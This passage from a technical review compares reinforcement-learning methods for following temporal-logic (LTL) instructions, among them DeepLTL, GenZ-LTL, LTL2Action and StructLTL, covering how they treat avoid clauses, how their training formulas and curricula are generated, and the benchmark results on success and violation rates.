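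### DeepLTL's threshold

The threshold that DeepLTL uses to decide which labels to forbid applies to the difference between two estimated values. If the agent is in state s and following the path p, a label that leads to automaton state q′ counts as forbidden when

$$V^\pi(s,\sigma_p[i\ldots]) \;-\; \max_{\sigma'\in\zeta_{q'}} V^\pi(s,\sigma') \;\ge\; \lambda$$

The first term is the estimated value of continuing with the remaining subgoals on the path. The second is the value of the best list of subgoals from q′. Jackermeier and Abate set the threshold λ to 0.4 in all their experiments. A higher λ gives the policy more freedom to leave the path.

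Suppose an agent in LetterWorld is following ¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j)), has reached k, and is four steps from j. With a discount factor of 0.94, success in four steps has a value of about 0.78. If the agent steps on h, it has to go back to k and then to j, which might take ten steps and have a value of 0.54. The difference of 0.24 is below the threshold, so the program leaves h out of the list of things to avoid. This is correct, because the formula allows a second attempt. A label that makes success impossible leads to a state with no lists. Under the usual convention, the maximum over an empty set is minus infinity, so such a label always counts as forbidden.

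The effect of the threshold also depends on task length. A success more than 14 steps away in LetterWorld is worth less than 0.4, as is one more than about 460 steps away in ZoneEnv. On tasks that long, the rule no longer forbids any recoverable mistake, provided the estimated value of recovering is above zero. The agent may then take long detours, but it can still avoid fatal labels.

### Avoidance as a constraint in GenZ-LTL

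DeepLTL combines the reward for success and the penalty for a violation in a single value function. Guo and colleagues keep the two separate in GenZ-LTL. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its subgoal and 0 otherwise. A second signal, h, is +1 when the agent is touching something forbidden and −1 otherwise.

The agent learns an ordinary value function V_r for the reward and another function for the safety signal:

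$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t)$$

V_h scores a route by its worst moment instead of adding up all the moments. A route that crosses yellow for one step out of 200 gets +1, the same as a route that stays in yellow throughout, and only a route that never touches yellow gets −1. A fast arrival cannot offset the violation because V_h does not depend on speed.

The aim is then to maximise V_r while keeping V_h at or below 0, from every state where some policy could avoid a violation. From states where a violation is unavoidable, the aim is to make V_h as small as possible. The agent does not know in advance which states are which, so Guo and colleagues use a standard method for constrained optimisation, a Lagrange multiplier. In simplified form, training solves

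$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\big]$$

Here λ(s) is the weight of the penalty for danger (it is unrelated to DeepLTL's threshold), and another small network learns it for each state and subgoal. Where V_h is above 0, training raises λ(s), so the policy gains more by avoiding the danger. Where V_h is below 0, training lowers λ(s), and the policy can concentrate on reaching the target. DeepLTL's penalty is the same in every situation.

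The "hard" constraint is less strict than its name suggests. If imprecise driving makes the agent break the clause with probability p, a network that learns the average outcome will estimate V_h as p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This estimate is at or below 0 for any p up to one half, so the constraint as written would allow far more violations than Guo and colleagues measured.

Part of the explanation may be that GenZ-LTL trains on many subgoals in a row. An early violation ends the episode, so the agent loses the discounted reward for all later subgoals, which could total around 4 in ZoneEnv. In DeepLTL's training, a violation turns a possible +1 into −1, a loss of at most 2.

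### Why the violations happen

One possible cause is that discounting leads the agent to trade a small risk for speed, as in the earlier example of the detour and the short cut. Suppose a risky route saves m steps and breaks the formula with probability p, and that violations happen at about the same time as successes. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a discount factor γ, the risky route has the higher expected return if

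$$p < \frac{1-\gamma^m}{2}$$

In ZoneEnv, where γ is 0.998, saving 50 steps justifies a violation risk of up to 4.8%, and saving 100 steps a risk of up to 9.1%. DeepLTL's violation rates on the ZoneEnv formulas in the table are similar. Jackermeier and Abate give a more extreme example for endless tasks. One action always succeeds, while the other fails 1% of the time but collects rewards twice as often. The riskier action has the higher return for any discount factor above about 0.01.

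However, this cannot explain the violations in LetterWorld. The agent sees the whole grid and its moves have predictable results, so stepping on a forbidden letter is certain to give −1, which is worse than the 0 for running out of time. Violations there must come from incomplete learning. The trade does not fit the last row of the table well either. On that formula, GenZ-LTL was both safer and faster than DeepLTL, needing 388 steps per success instead of 524.

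Two experiments could measure the effect of this trade in ZoneEnv. One would retrain DeepLTL with a penalty of −5, which would lower the acceptable risk for saving 50 steps from 4.8% to 1.6%. The other would train it with eventual discounting, under which saving steps earns nothing. Jackermeier and Abate describe how to do this but leave the experiment to future work.

A second possible cause is that violations are too rare in training for the agent to learn from them. When a formula forbids one letter in LetterWorld, an agent that ignores the avoid clause gets the same result as one that follows it in 93% of episodes. GenZ-LTL draws its subgoals uniformly, and they forbid five or six of the 11 other letters on average. An agent that ignored the avoid clauses would violate about a third of these subgoals. DeepLTL's curriculum in LetterWorld never forbids more than three letters at a time.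 GenZ-LTL's lower violation rates could therefore come from its training tasks instead of its constraint. Training DeepLTL with avoid clauses that forbid as many letters would show how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

Guo and colleagues tracked violation rates during training on formulas with three steps. The rates fell for all methods, but GenZ-LTL's stayed close to zero while the others levelled off higher. Guo and colleagues attribute this plateau to the conflict between progress and safety. Having too few violations to learn from would produce a similar curve, because an agent experiences fewer violations as it improves.

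Violations also become more common as a formula forbids more things, partly because the task gets harder for any agent. In the LetterWorld rows of the table, DeepLTL's violation rate rises from 1% to 2% to 3% as the formula forbids one, two and three letters. Each rate is about a seventh of the blind agent's, so there is no sign that the extra letters confuse DeepLTL, although the rates are rounded and each comes from only one or two formulas.

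The results are different when agents must avoid more than three letters. Jackermeier and Abate tested ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which forbids five letters until the agent reaches f. DeepLTL succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 98% on a much more complicated formula whose automaton has 656 states. An agent that ignored the avoid clause would succeed about 68% of the time. Forbidden squares surround the starting square in only about one map in a thousand, so blocked routes explain almost none of the failures. DeepLTL never had to avoid as many as five letters in training, which may be why it did only moderately better. But some of the failures may be timeouts, and the agent sampled its actions from its learned probabilities, which raises its violation rate.

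Finally, the network that encodes the formula may not distinguish what to reach from what to avoid. This is unlikely in DeepLTL, which encodes the two sets separately and joins the results in a fixed order, and in GenZ-LTL, whose simplified observation also keeps them apart. LTL2Action has to learn from rewards that a "not" in the syntax tree reverses the meaning of what is below it. Its violation rates in LetterWorld are well above the blind agent's, 47% compared with 14% in the worst case, which could mean that it sometimes heads for the forbidden letter. But it also takes about 38 steps on that formula, compared with 11 for DeepLTL, which may give it more chances to reach that letter by accident. The violation rate is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between training runs.

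León and colleagues' method could distinguish an agent that confuses the letter to reach with the letter to avoid from one that ignores the formula. Researchers could give the agent ¬a U b and then ¬b U a on a map where a and b are equally far from it. An agent that follows the formulas would go to b the first time and a the second. One that confuses the two letters would do the reverse, and one that ignores the formulas would take the same route both times.

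Guo and colleagues found that GenZ-LTL was safer than DeepLTL even without the simplified observation, and they credit this gain to the constraint. But the two agents also differ in their training tasks, in the number of subgoals the policy receives and in how much future reward they lose after a violation. Replacing GenZ-LTL's constraint with a fixed penalty of −1, and changing nothing else, would isolate the constraint's effect.

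## How the choice of training formulas changes the results

DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL treat avoid clauses differently, but they also train on different tasks, and the published results do not separate the two effects. Most comparisons between formula-following agents have the same problem. A program randomly samples each agent's training tasks, and every such program leaves some tasks out. An agent may therefore fail on a new formula because its network is weak or because it never trained on anything similar.

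### What the generators can and cannot produce

Vaezipoor and colleagues generate LTL2Action's training formulas with a recursive grammar. For a partially ordered task, the grammar puts "eventually" (F) in front of each step, nests the steps inside one another and joins the sequences with "and". An "or" can appear only inside a step, so the grammar cannot produce F (a ∧ F b) ∨ F (c ∧ F d), which lets the agent choose between two whole sequences.

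Since no letter can appear twice in an avoidance task, the program cannot produce an instruction as ordinary as "stay out of b until you have been to a, then go to b":

$$\neg b \;\mathsf{U}\; (a \wedge \mathsf{F}\, b)$$

It cannot produce the running example either, because ¬yellow U (green ∧ F blue) forbids nothing on the way to blue.

The rule against repeated letters also makes the training tasks more forgiving. Because letters don't repeat and progression adds fallbacks, no single letter can break a single-sequence formula after its first step. In ZoneEnv, LTL2Action trained only on single sequences, so after reaching its first target, the agent never had to avoid a colour that would immediately break the formula.

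Vaezipoor and colleagues call their mixture of short and long formulas an implicit curriculum. Avoidance formulas have one or two sequences of one to three steps each. If each number of sequences and each length is equally likely, one formula in six has only one step and one in 18 has the maximum of six. In ZoneEnv they used at most two steps, and therefore only 36 formulas, because longer tasks gave the agent a reward too rarely.

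Yalcinkaya and colleagues generate their RAD automata by randomly changing a series of reach-avoid steps, which can add shortcuts and setbacks. Every automaton stops permanently once it accepts or rejects, so this method cannot generate endless tasks.

They train the encoder on these automata first and then freeze it, because learning to read automata and to act at the same time is hard when rewards are rare. Freezing makes the generator more important, because if it seldom produces some type of automaton, later training cannot improve how the encoder handles that type.

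Guo and colleagues blame this fixed distribution for the agent's lower success on their longer formulas, which fell from 90% to 82% in LetterWorld and from 94% to 70% in ZoneEnv. If errors only added up with the number of targets, the rates would be about 84% in LetterWorld and 90% in ZoneEnv, which would explain most of the drop in LetterWorld but little of the drop in ZoneEnv. However, the agent almost never violated the longer ZoneEnv formulas, and its successful episodes took 647 of the 1,000 steps on average, so many of its failures may have been episodes that ran out of time.

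Jackermeier and Abate found a similar pattern with automaton size. The same method succeeded in 87% to 99% of episodes on ZoneEnv tasks whose automata had four to eight states, but in 65% and 66% on two formulas with 15 and 19 states. Success rates on the two larger formulas had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points across five training runs, so some runs must have succeeded much more often than others.

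DeepLTL and StructLTL train on random lists of reach-avoid subgoals, and touching anything that the current subgoal forbids ends the episode. Training therefore never includes mistakes that the agent can recover from, such as stepping on h after k in ¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j)), which only delays the agent.

The training lists are also shorter than many test formulas require. Jackermeier and colleagues handle an endless task by repeating its loop twice, so "alternate between green and blue forever" becomes a list of four subgoals, twice as long as the longest list in StructLTL's training. Every endless task with two or more places to visit therefore needs a longer list than any StructLTL was trained on.

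GenZ-LTL trains on single subgoals drawn uniformly at random. According to Jackermeier and colleagues, its code draws only subgoals that the environment can satisfy. This may be why its value function gave the higher value to the impossible subgoal "blue and green at once" in Guo and colleagues' test of subgoal switching.

A uniform draw also rarely produces simple tasks. In LetterWorld, "reach a, avoid nothing" is one of 2,048 subgoals with the target a. Half of the subgoals forbid six letters or more, and only 11% forbid three or fewer. DeepLTL's lists never forbid more than three letters at a step, so nearly nine tenths of GenZ-LTL's training subgoals forbid more letters than any step in DeepLTL's training.

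### The curricula

Jackermeier and Abate give the following curriculum for DeepLTL in LetterWorld. The "letters" columns refer to each subgoal in the list.

| Stage | Subgoals in the list | Letters that count as the target | Forbidden letters | Success rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 2 | "Satisfactory", no figure |
| 3 | 2 | Up to 2 | Up to 2 | "Satisfactory", no figure |
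| 4 | 3 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Final stage |

In ZoneEnv, the lists have at most two subgoals in every training stage. Avoid clauses first appear in the second stage. Later stages allow more alternatives and more forbidden colours, and add lists that require the robot to stay in one colour. FlatWorld has two stages, and the agent moves to the second when its success rate reaches 80%.

Jackermeier and colleagues specify every threshold for StructLTL and measure success over the latest 256 episodes. This is their curriculum for ZoneEnv-NM.

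| Stage | Subgoals in the list | Avoid clauses | Lists that ask the robot to stay in a colour | Success rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | None | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | None | None | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | One colour, at every step | None | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | One colour, at every step | None | 90% |
| 5 | 1 or 2 | One or more colours, at 70% of steps | 60%, for 30 time steps | 90% |
| 6 | 1 or 2 | As in stage 5 | 20%, for 60 time steps | 90% |
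| 7 | 1 or 2 | As in stage 5, and more varied in the "stay" lists | 20%, for 60 time steps | Final stage |

The warehouse curriculum also has seven stages, with thresholds of 90%, 95%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 90%. Stage 2 introduces combinations such as "crate and region A", stage 3 adds longer lists, and stage 4 adds avoid clauses. An agent that never reaches a stage's threshold never trains on the later stages, so two runs of the same experiment can train on different tasks.

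The early stages help because an agent that moves at random succeeds more often in them. In LetterWorld, every letter covers two squares in random positions, so such an agent is equally likely to hit any letter first. By a rough calculation, it hits its target before the forbidden letter about half the time in stage 1. In stage 4, with one target and three forbidden letters per step, it does so about a quarter of the time at each step and completes all three steps in about one episode in 64. Nearly all the other episodes that end early give it a reward of −1, while running out of time carries no penalty. An untrained agent that started in stage 4 could therefore learn to avoid all letters before it learned to reach any.

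Both groups also trained agents without the curriculum. Jackermeier and Abate trained DeepLTL in LetterWorld on random lists of three subgoals from the start. With the curriculum, DeepLTL learned in fewer steps and its results varied less between runs. Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL in the warehouse only on tasks from the final stage. The agent still learned a successful policy, but with the curriculum it learned faster and reached a higher final success rate.

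These comparisons are better evidence of how fast agents learn than of how well they handle unfamiliar formulas. DeepLTL's curves come from randomly drawn reach-avoid formulas much like its training lists. StructLTL's come from the usual warehouse tasks, which include formulas that the generator did not produce, but not the held-out conjunctions or the twelve-step chains. The comparisons also change two things at once, because the curriculum puts easy tasks first and includes many more of them. A third agent that trained on all the stages mixed together, as LTL2Action did in 2021, would show whether the order matters.

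### Different training formulas for LTL2Action

Later studies that use LTL2Action as a baseline have reached different findings about which training formulas work. Jackermeier and Abate drew theirs from a family of reach-avoid tasks that they say contains only single sequences, and found that more complex formulas made the agent worse. Jackermeier and colleagues found that a curriculum helped, but Abate and colleagues, in their work on SemLTL, said that a curriculum did not help LTL2Action in LetterWorld.

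The three findings may be compatible. Difficult formulas could hurt an agent that receives them from the start and help one that builds up to them. LetterWorld may be easy enough to learn without a gradual start. But the groups describe these trials in a sentence or two and give no success rates, so it is hard to tell how large the effects were.

Jackermeier and colleagues report that LTL2Action needed varied formulas even in the early stages of the curriculum, whereas the other agents could start with single targets. LTL2Action processes the syntax of the formula, so its network must be trained on every operator to learn what each one does. In StructLTL, the automaton handles "until" and "eventually".

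Their curriculum for LTL2Action in ZoneEnv-NM uses formulas of the form

$$\neg a \;\mathsf{U}\; \big((b \vee c) \wedge \dots\big)$$

with more steps and more alternatives in later stages. These are again single sequences. "Visit purple and visit green, in any order" joins two sequences with "and", which this family never does, so LTL2Action was at a disadvantage on such tasks that had nothing to do with its graph network.

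The earlier results of Jackermeier and Abate allow a rough check on how much this matters. In ZoneEnv, LTL2Action succeeded in 47% of episodes on the three formulas that join parallel tasks with "and", compared with 76% on the other three. In LetterWorld, it succeeded in 65% of episodes on the three formulas of this type and 58% on the other two. These results show no consistent penalty for joining tasks with "and", but the formulas are few and also differ in other ways.

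### Pretraining without an environment

Vaezipoor and colleagues also pretrained LTL2Action on formulas in LTLBootcamp, a task with no map, before training it in an environment. At each step the agent chooses one proposition to make true, and the program progresses the formula. The reward is the usual +1 or −1, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the return is highest when the agent satisfies the formula in as few steps as possible.

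In partially ordered tasks, the agent can save steps by choosing a good order. With the sequences "c, a, b" and "d, a", it can choose d, c, a, b and finish in four steps instead of five, because one a counts for both sequences. Finding the shortest solution is computationally intractable for most of the larger tasks.

When learning leveled off, Vaezipoor and colleagues transferred the formula encoder to the real task and continued training it there. They did not transfer the part of the network that chooses actions, since moving a robot and choosing a letter are different actions. They kept that part to a single layer so that most of the learning would have to happen in the encoder.

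Pretraining sped up learning in LetterWorld for both the graph network and the GRU, and in ZoneEnv for the graph network. It made little difference on larger formulas, where the graph network's total reward rose by 0.07 on avoidance tasks with three conjuncts and by only 0.01 in the other tests. The discounted returns suggest that the pretrained agent finished the large partially ordered tasks two or three steps sooner, out of roughly 50 to 80.

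One would expect a small effect, because LTLBootcamp draws its formulas from the same distribution as the later training. The agent gets more practice but sees no new kinds of formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest future work on an encoder that captures the meaning of LTL without depending on a distribution of tasks.

LTLBootcamp may also teach little about avoid clauses. For the formula ¬a U k, the right choice is k, and the agent has no reason to choose a whether a is forbidden or merely irrelevant. On a grid the difference matters, because a may lie on the way to k. The agent does receive −1 when it tries a early in training, so the encoder can learn something about forbidden letters, but a good policy in LTLBootcamp barely uses that information.

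Yalcinkaya and colleagues' 2025 method for training an automaton encoder does not have this weakness, because the encoder has to distinguish tasks such as "not a until k" and "not b until k".

LTLBootcamp also allows only one proposition to be true at a time, so no choice the agent makes can satisfy F (crate ∧ region A). This limit did not matter in LetterWorld or ZoneEnv, but to prepare an agent for the warehouse, LTLBootcamp would have to let it choose combinations of propositions.

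### The number of formulas, subgoals and propositions

Some methods learn skills from the training formulas and recombine them for new ones. Jackermeier and Abate describe a transfer algorithm by Liu and colleagues (2024) that trains skills on a set of instructions and combines them at test time. Such methods depend on the training formulas containing all the necessary subtasks. Jackermeier and Abate point out that an earlier method, by Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018), fails on new formulas whose subtasks did not occur in training.

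A training set can cover every subtask with only a small fraction of the possible formulas. LetterWorld has 132 subtasks of the form "reach one letter while avoiding another". A random avoidance formula from the 2021 generator contains three of them on average, so about 240 formulas should include every subtask at least once, although the generator can produce more than 970 million formulas. However, practising a subtask once is not enough to learn it. The calculation also ignores the difficulty of starting each subtask where the previous one ended, and how much worse an agent does when it doesn't plan ahead.

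Agents need more practice when the formulas draw on a larger vocabulary. Jackermeier and Abate trained DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL in versions of FlatWorld with 8, 12, 16 and 20 coloured regions. They could use the same network throughout because the observation in FlatWorld does not depend on the number of regions. As the number of regions rose, success rates generally fell and results varied more between training runs. Jackermeier and Abate attribute the variation to runs in which the agent never learned to reach one of the colours and therefore failed every task that required it.

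This experiment keeps the method fixed and changes the training tasks, but the test tasks change with them. An agent with 20 regions is trained and tested on more varied tasks, so the results do not show how a larger training vocabulary affects performance on a given formula.

### Isolating the effect of the training formulas

Few experiments vary the training formulas while keeping the method and the new test formulas the same. Kuo, Katz and Barbu came closest by training on ten times as many formulas, which made their agent succeed much more often on new ones. León and colleagues similarly compared training with six and 20 objects for single instructions, and the results depended on the network.

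The warehouse experiments of Jackermeier and colleagues are a third case, though their purpose was to compare methods. DeepLTL did far better on tasks with both objects when its training included conjunctions of three propositions, but the two sets of test tasks differed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

None of these experiments varies the depth of the training formulas, the number of parallel sequences or the number of forbidden propositions. These features differ most between the generators, and most out-of-distribution tests change one of them. Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's decline on long lists to the length of the lists it was trained on, but nobody has tested this by training DeepLTL on longer lists.

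A direct test would be to train 27 copies of one agent that reads formulas, such as LTL2Action, each on a different distribution of formulas. The distributions would cover every combination of maximum depth, number of parallel sequences and number of forbidden propositions per step, with each set to one, two or three. All 27 copies would train for the same number of steps and then be tested on the same formulas. For a test formula with three parallel sequences, the results of the copies trained on such formulas would show how hard it is, and the gap between them and the other copies would show how much unfamiliarity lowers performance. Vaezipoor and colleagues' test with a third conjunct lacked this comparison.

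This test should include formulas that no agent trained on, such as ones with six steps, and formulas with repeated letters, which the 2021 generator excludes. It would need to count violations and timeouts separately, since training with more forbidden propositions might make an agent both safer and slower.

For agents that follow subgoals, it would be more informative to swap the generators, training DeepLTL on GenZ-LTL's avoid sets and GenZ-LTL on DeepLTL's. If the violation rates changed with the generator, GenZ-LTL's safety constraint would explain less of the difference between the two methods.

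Comparing training distributions used to take much longer. In 2021, one LTL2Action run with the graph network took about 26 hours in LetterWorld. Jackermeier and colleagues now train ten seeds of a method in ZoneEnv-NM in about 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, training ten seeds on each of the 27 distributions would take about 14 hours.

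## Where the methods are compared side by side, and where results conflict

Until someone runs such a controlled experiment, the main evidence about which method generalises best comes from studies that run several methods on the same test formulas. Two research groups produced the comparisons below, and each included its own method. Zijian Guo, İlker Işık, H. M. Sabbir Ahmad and Wenchao Li created both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark on which it ranks first. Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate created DeepLTL and later worked on StructLTL and SemLTL, which rank first in their own comparisons. The most trustworthy figures are therefore those that one group reports for the other group's method and that match the other group's own figures.

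### Five methods in SpecRLBench

Guo and colleagues released *SpecRLBench* in April 2026. Its 19 environment variants are built on LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a simulated seven-joint robot arm. The arm has to move its gripper into some coloured regions of space and keep out of others, but it never grasps anything. Guo and colleagues ran the published code of five methods, used the same policy and value network sizes for all of them, and trained each for 15 million steps. One of the five, RAD-embeddings, is the automaton-reading agent of Yalcinkaya and colleagues.

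The in-distribution formulas average 2.6 targets, and every out-of-distribution formula has five. The table again compares the measured success rates with those that accumulated errors alone would produce. Here that is about s^(5/2.6), where s is the success rate on the in-distribution formulas.

| Environment and method | Success, in-distribution | Success, out-of-distribution | Predicted from errors adding up | Violations, out-of-distribution |
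|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, LTL2Action | 59% | 1% | 36% | 23% |
| LetterWorld, GCRL-LTL | 76% | 66% | 59% | 10% |
| LetterWorld, RAD-embeddings | 91% | 79% | 83% | 11% |
| LetterWorld, DeepLTL | 83% | 70% | 70% | 3% |
| LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL | 98% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| ZoneEnv, LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 35% | 40% |
| ZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 73% | 11% |
| ZoneEnv, RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 85% | 15% |
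| ZoneEnv, DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 72% | 13% |
| ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% | 1% |
| Robot arm, LTL2Action | 37% | 0% | 15% | 53% |
| Robot arm, GCRL-LTL | 90% | 82% | 82% | 17% |
| Robot arm, RAD-embeddings | 96% | 75% | 92% | 2% |
| Robot arm, DeepLTL | 98% | 95% | 96% | 2% |
| Robot arm, GenZ-LTL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the declines to unseen automata and longer lists of subgoals. DeepLTL's results show no sign of this, since its success rate fell in all three environments by almost exactly the amount expected from accumulated errors. LTL2Action's success rate fell much further than that in all three, and RAD-embeddings' did so in ZoneEnv and on the arm. In ZoneEnv, however, RAD-embeddings' successful episodes took 715 of the 1,000 steps, so the time limit probably caused some of its failures.

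GenZ-LTL had the highest success rate in every test. The ranking of the other methods depended on the environment. On the longer formulas, RAD-embeddings' success rate was 9 percentage points higher than DeepLTL's in LetterWorld but 20 points lower on the arm.

"In-distribution" does not mean the same thing for all five methods, because each generates its own training tasks. Three of the five in-distribution ZoneEnv formulas require three targets, but DeepLTL's usual ZoneEnv curriculum stops at lists of two. The generator that Vaezipoor and colleagues built for LTL2Action in 2021 could not have produced any of the five LetterWorld formulas. GenZ-LTL trains on single subgoals, so even the out-of-distribution formulas contain little that is new to it.

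One of the in-distribution formulas also forbids less than it seems to:

$$\neg(c \vee d) \;\mathsf{U}\; \big((\neg e \;\mathsf{U}\; l) \wedge \mathsf{F}\, g\big)$$

An agent that reaches l without touching e, and visits g at some point, satisfies the whole formula even if it crosses c and d on the way, although the formula seems to forbid c and d for a while. This is because "until" allows its right-hand side to hold from the first moment, and here the right-hand side is itself a task for the future. The ban on c and d matters only if the agent touches e too early. The same is true of the ZoneEnv version, where an agent may drive through yellow.

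### Longer sequences, more alternatives, more to avoid

In LetterWorld, Guo and colleagues also varied one feature of the formulas at a time. They lengthened sequences from 2 to 10 steps, first without avoid clauses and then with one at each step. The success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily as the sequences without avoid clauses got longer.

In the next experiment, each step accepts any of several letters. In a formula without avoid clauses, an extra alternative can never make the task harder, because every trace that satisfies F (a ∧ F k) also satisfies F ((a ∨ b) ∧ F (k ∨ l)). Yet LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to succeed less often as the number of alternatives rose. Neither accumulated errors nor a harder grid can explain this, so it is better evidence that the agents misinterpret formulas than the decline with length is. DeepLTL's usual curriculum never gives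 a step more than two target letters, so its encoder would not have seen larger sets.

More alternatives should also shorten the route, since more squares then count as the target. Most agents needed fewer steps per target, but GCRL-LTL needed about as many as before. Guo and colleagues suggest that the learned weights it uses to search the automaton do not always lead it to the best path. All five methods took more steps than the shortest routes, which were found with Dijkstra's algorithm.

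In sequences with avoid clauses, the extra letters were forbidden ones. Success rates fell as the formulas got longer and forbade more letters, and violation rates rose substantially for every method except GenZ-LTL. GenZ-LTL violated the fewest formulas, but its success rate also fell as the formulas grew. Ten-step formulas have to repeat letters, because they need ten targets and ten forbidden letters and the grid has only 12 letters.

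Other tests used in-distribution formulas in harder environments. Success fell and violations rose when a wheeled or four-legged robot replaced the simple one, when camera images replaced lidar, when the agent could sense only part of the grid, and when the zones moved. These tests measure control and perception more than how well the agent interprets formulas.

### Endless tasks and two robots

The methods differed most on tasks that never end. LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings cannot handle these tasks, so the table covers the other three methods. It gives the share of episodes in which each agent touched something the formula always forbids.

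| Environment and task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| ZoneEnv, response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| ZoneEnv, recurrence | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| ZoneEnv, persistence | 23% | 17% | 4% |
| Robot arm, response | 20% | 6% | 1% |
| Robot arm, recurrence | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| Robot arm, persistence | 18% | 3% | 0% |

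Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the thresholds that GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use to decide what to avoid, since a value that suits one formula may not suit another. The choice of formulas in LetterWorld also favours GenZ-LTL. The recurrence tasks there require the agent to visit five letters repeatedly and never touch six others. Six is twice as many forbidden letters as DeepLTL's usual curriculum includes, and close to the average in GenZ-LTL's training. The number of forbidden letters cannot be the whole explanation, because the ZoneEnv formulas forbid only two colours, which DeepLTL's training covers, and DeepLTL still violated the formula in about a third of the recurrence tasks.

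In the last test, Guo and colleagues controlled two robots in ZoneEnv without any new training. They converted a formula about both robots into one automaton and divided each step of the shortest path through it between the robots. Each robot used a copy of the same policy to carry out its part, while a central program tracked progress. The test did not account for collisions.

| Task for two robots | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
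|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 60% | 63% | 80% |
| Both robots in given zones at the same time | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| A mixture | 63% | 57% | 80% |

A single GenZ-LTL robot succeeded on 98% of the in-distribution formulas. If two robots each succeeded independently at that rate, both would succeed in 96% of episodes, but the rate in the first row is only 80%. Some of the loss must therefore come from splitting the task or from the presence of the other robot, and the test does not separate these effects. In the second row, GenZ-LTL almost never broke a formula, but about 30% of its episodes ended undecided. The robots cannot tell each other to wait, and Guo and colleagues note that some formulas cannot be satisfied without communication.

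On endless tasks for two robots, GenZ-LTL had violation rates of 6% to 8%, compared with 25% to 27% for GCRL-LTL and 17% to 48% for DeepLTL. The published counts of accepting visits for response tasks (up to 6,339) and persistence tasks (up to 29) appear to be swapped, because every step in the right zone counts as a visit only in persistence tasks.

### Tasks that reward looking ahead

Jackermeier and colleagues compared their method, StructLTL, with three others on 18 finite-horizon tasks, using ten training runs per method. Eight of the tasks are in ZoneEnv-NM, where all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple zone.

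| Task in ZoneEnv-NM | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F red ∧ (¬red U (green ∧ F yellow)) | 18% | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| F (red ∨ green) ∧ F yellow ∧ F purple | 59% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| ¬(purple ∨ yellow) U (red ∧ F green) | 51% | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| ¬green U ((red ∨ purple) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | 75% | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| The task with the yellow shortcut | 91% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
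| F (green ∧ (¬red U yellow)) ∧ F purple | 28% | 88% | 49% | 94% |
| F (yellow ∨ purple ∨ red) ∧ (¬yellow U green) | 35% | 89% | 65% | 94% |
| F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red | 35% | 78% | 51% | 92% |

GenZ-LTL and StructLTL both average 96% on the first five tasks. In the last three, the robot fails if it enters purple before green, and GenZ-LTL again succeeds as often as chance predicts. In the sixth and eighth tasks, a random order puts green before purple half the time. In the seventh, the robot can start with green, purple or red, and only purple makes it fail, so a random choice succeeds two times in three.

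GenZ-LTL's lead in *SpecRLBench* is therefore compatible with its failures here. In *SpecRLBench* no letter or zone disappears because of what the agent did, so a myopic agent loses a little time at worst. On a mixed list, the ranking of the two methods depends on how many tasks contain a trap. Based on the averages in the table, DeepLTL would overtake GenZ-LTL if more than about 13% of the tasks had one. The share is 0% in *SpecRLBench* and 38% in the ZoneEnv-NM list, and neither group offers evidence about the share in practical tasks.

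Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of GenZ-LTL. Their agent reports failure when it runs out of subgoals, although a different order might have worked. If the agent can restart in the same environment, they suggest trying the possible sequences one after another. That would solve the purple trap but involve some failed attempts, so it suits a simulator better than a robot, which may be unable to undo a failure.

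Each benchmark's design also suits its creators' method. GenZ-LTL's observation reduction needs observations that a program can split by proposition, and every environment in *SpecRLBench* provides them with the proposition-dependent part already separate. Jackermeier and colleagues also tested GenZ-LTL in ZoneEnv-NM without the reduction, and its average on the first five tasks fell from 96% to 91%, about the same as DeepLTL's 92%. The reduction therefore accounts for GenZ-LTL's lead over DeepLTL, at least on those tasks.

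The reduction does not work in WarehouseEnv, so only the weaker version of GenZ-LTL could be run there. Over the ten warehouse tasks, StructLTL succeeded in 93% of episodes on average, DeepLTL in 77%, the weaker GenZ-LTL in 75% and LTL2Action in 41%. But on the task of going to region A without picking anything up, then to the door, then to region B, StructLTL succeeded in 80% of episodes, compared with 93% for the weaker GenZ-LTL and 88% for DeepLTL. Success rates also varied widely between training runs. For the task of carrying a vase to region A and putting it down, the 95% confidence interval for the weaker GenZ-LTL runs from 50% to 100%.

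### The same method in different papers

Four studies ran some of the same methods on short formulas in LetterWorld or ZoneEnv. Their lists of formulas differ, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Environment and study | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, SemLTL study | 67% | 98% | – |
| LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL study | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, *SpecRLBench* | 59% | 83% | 98% |
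| ZoneEnv with eight colours, SemLTL study | 52% | 93% | – |
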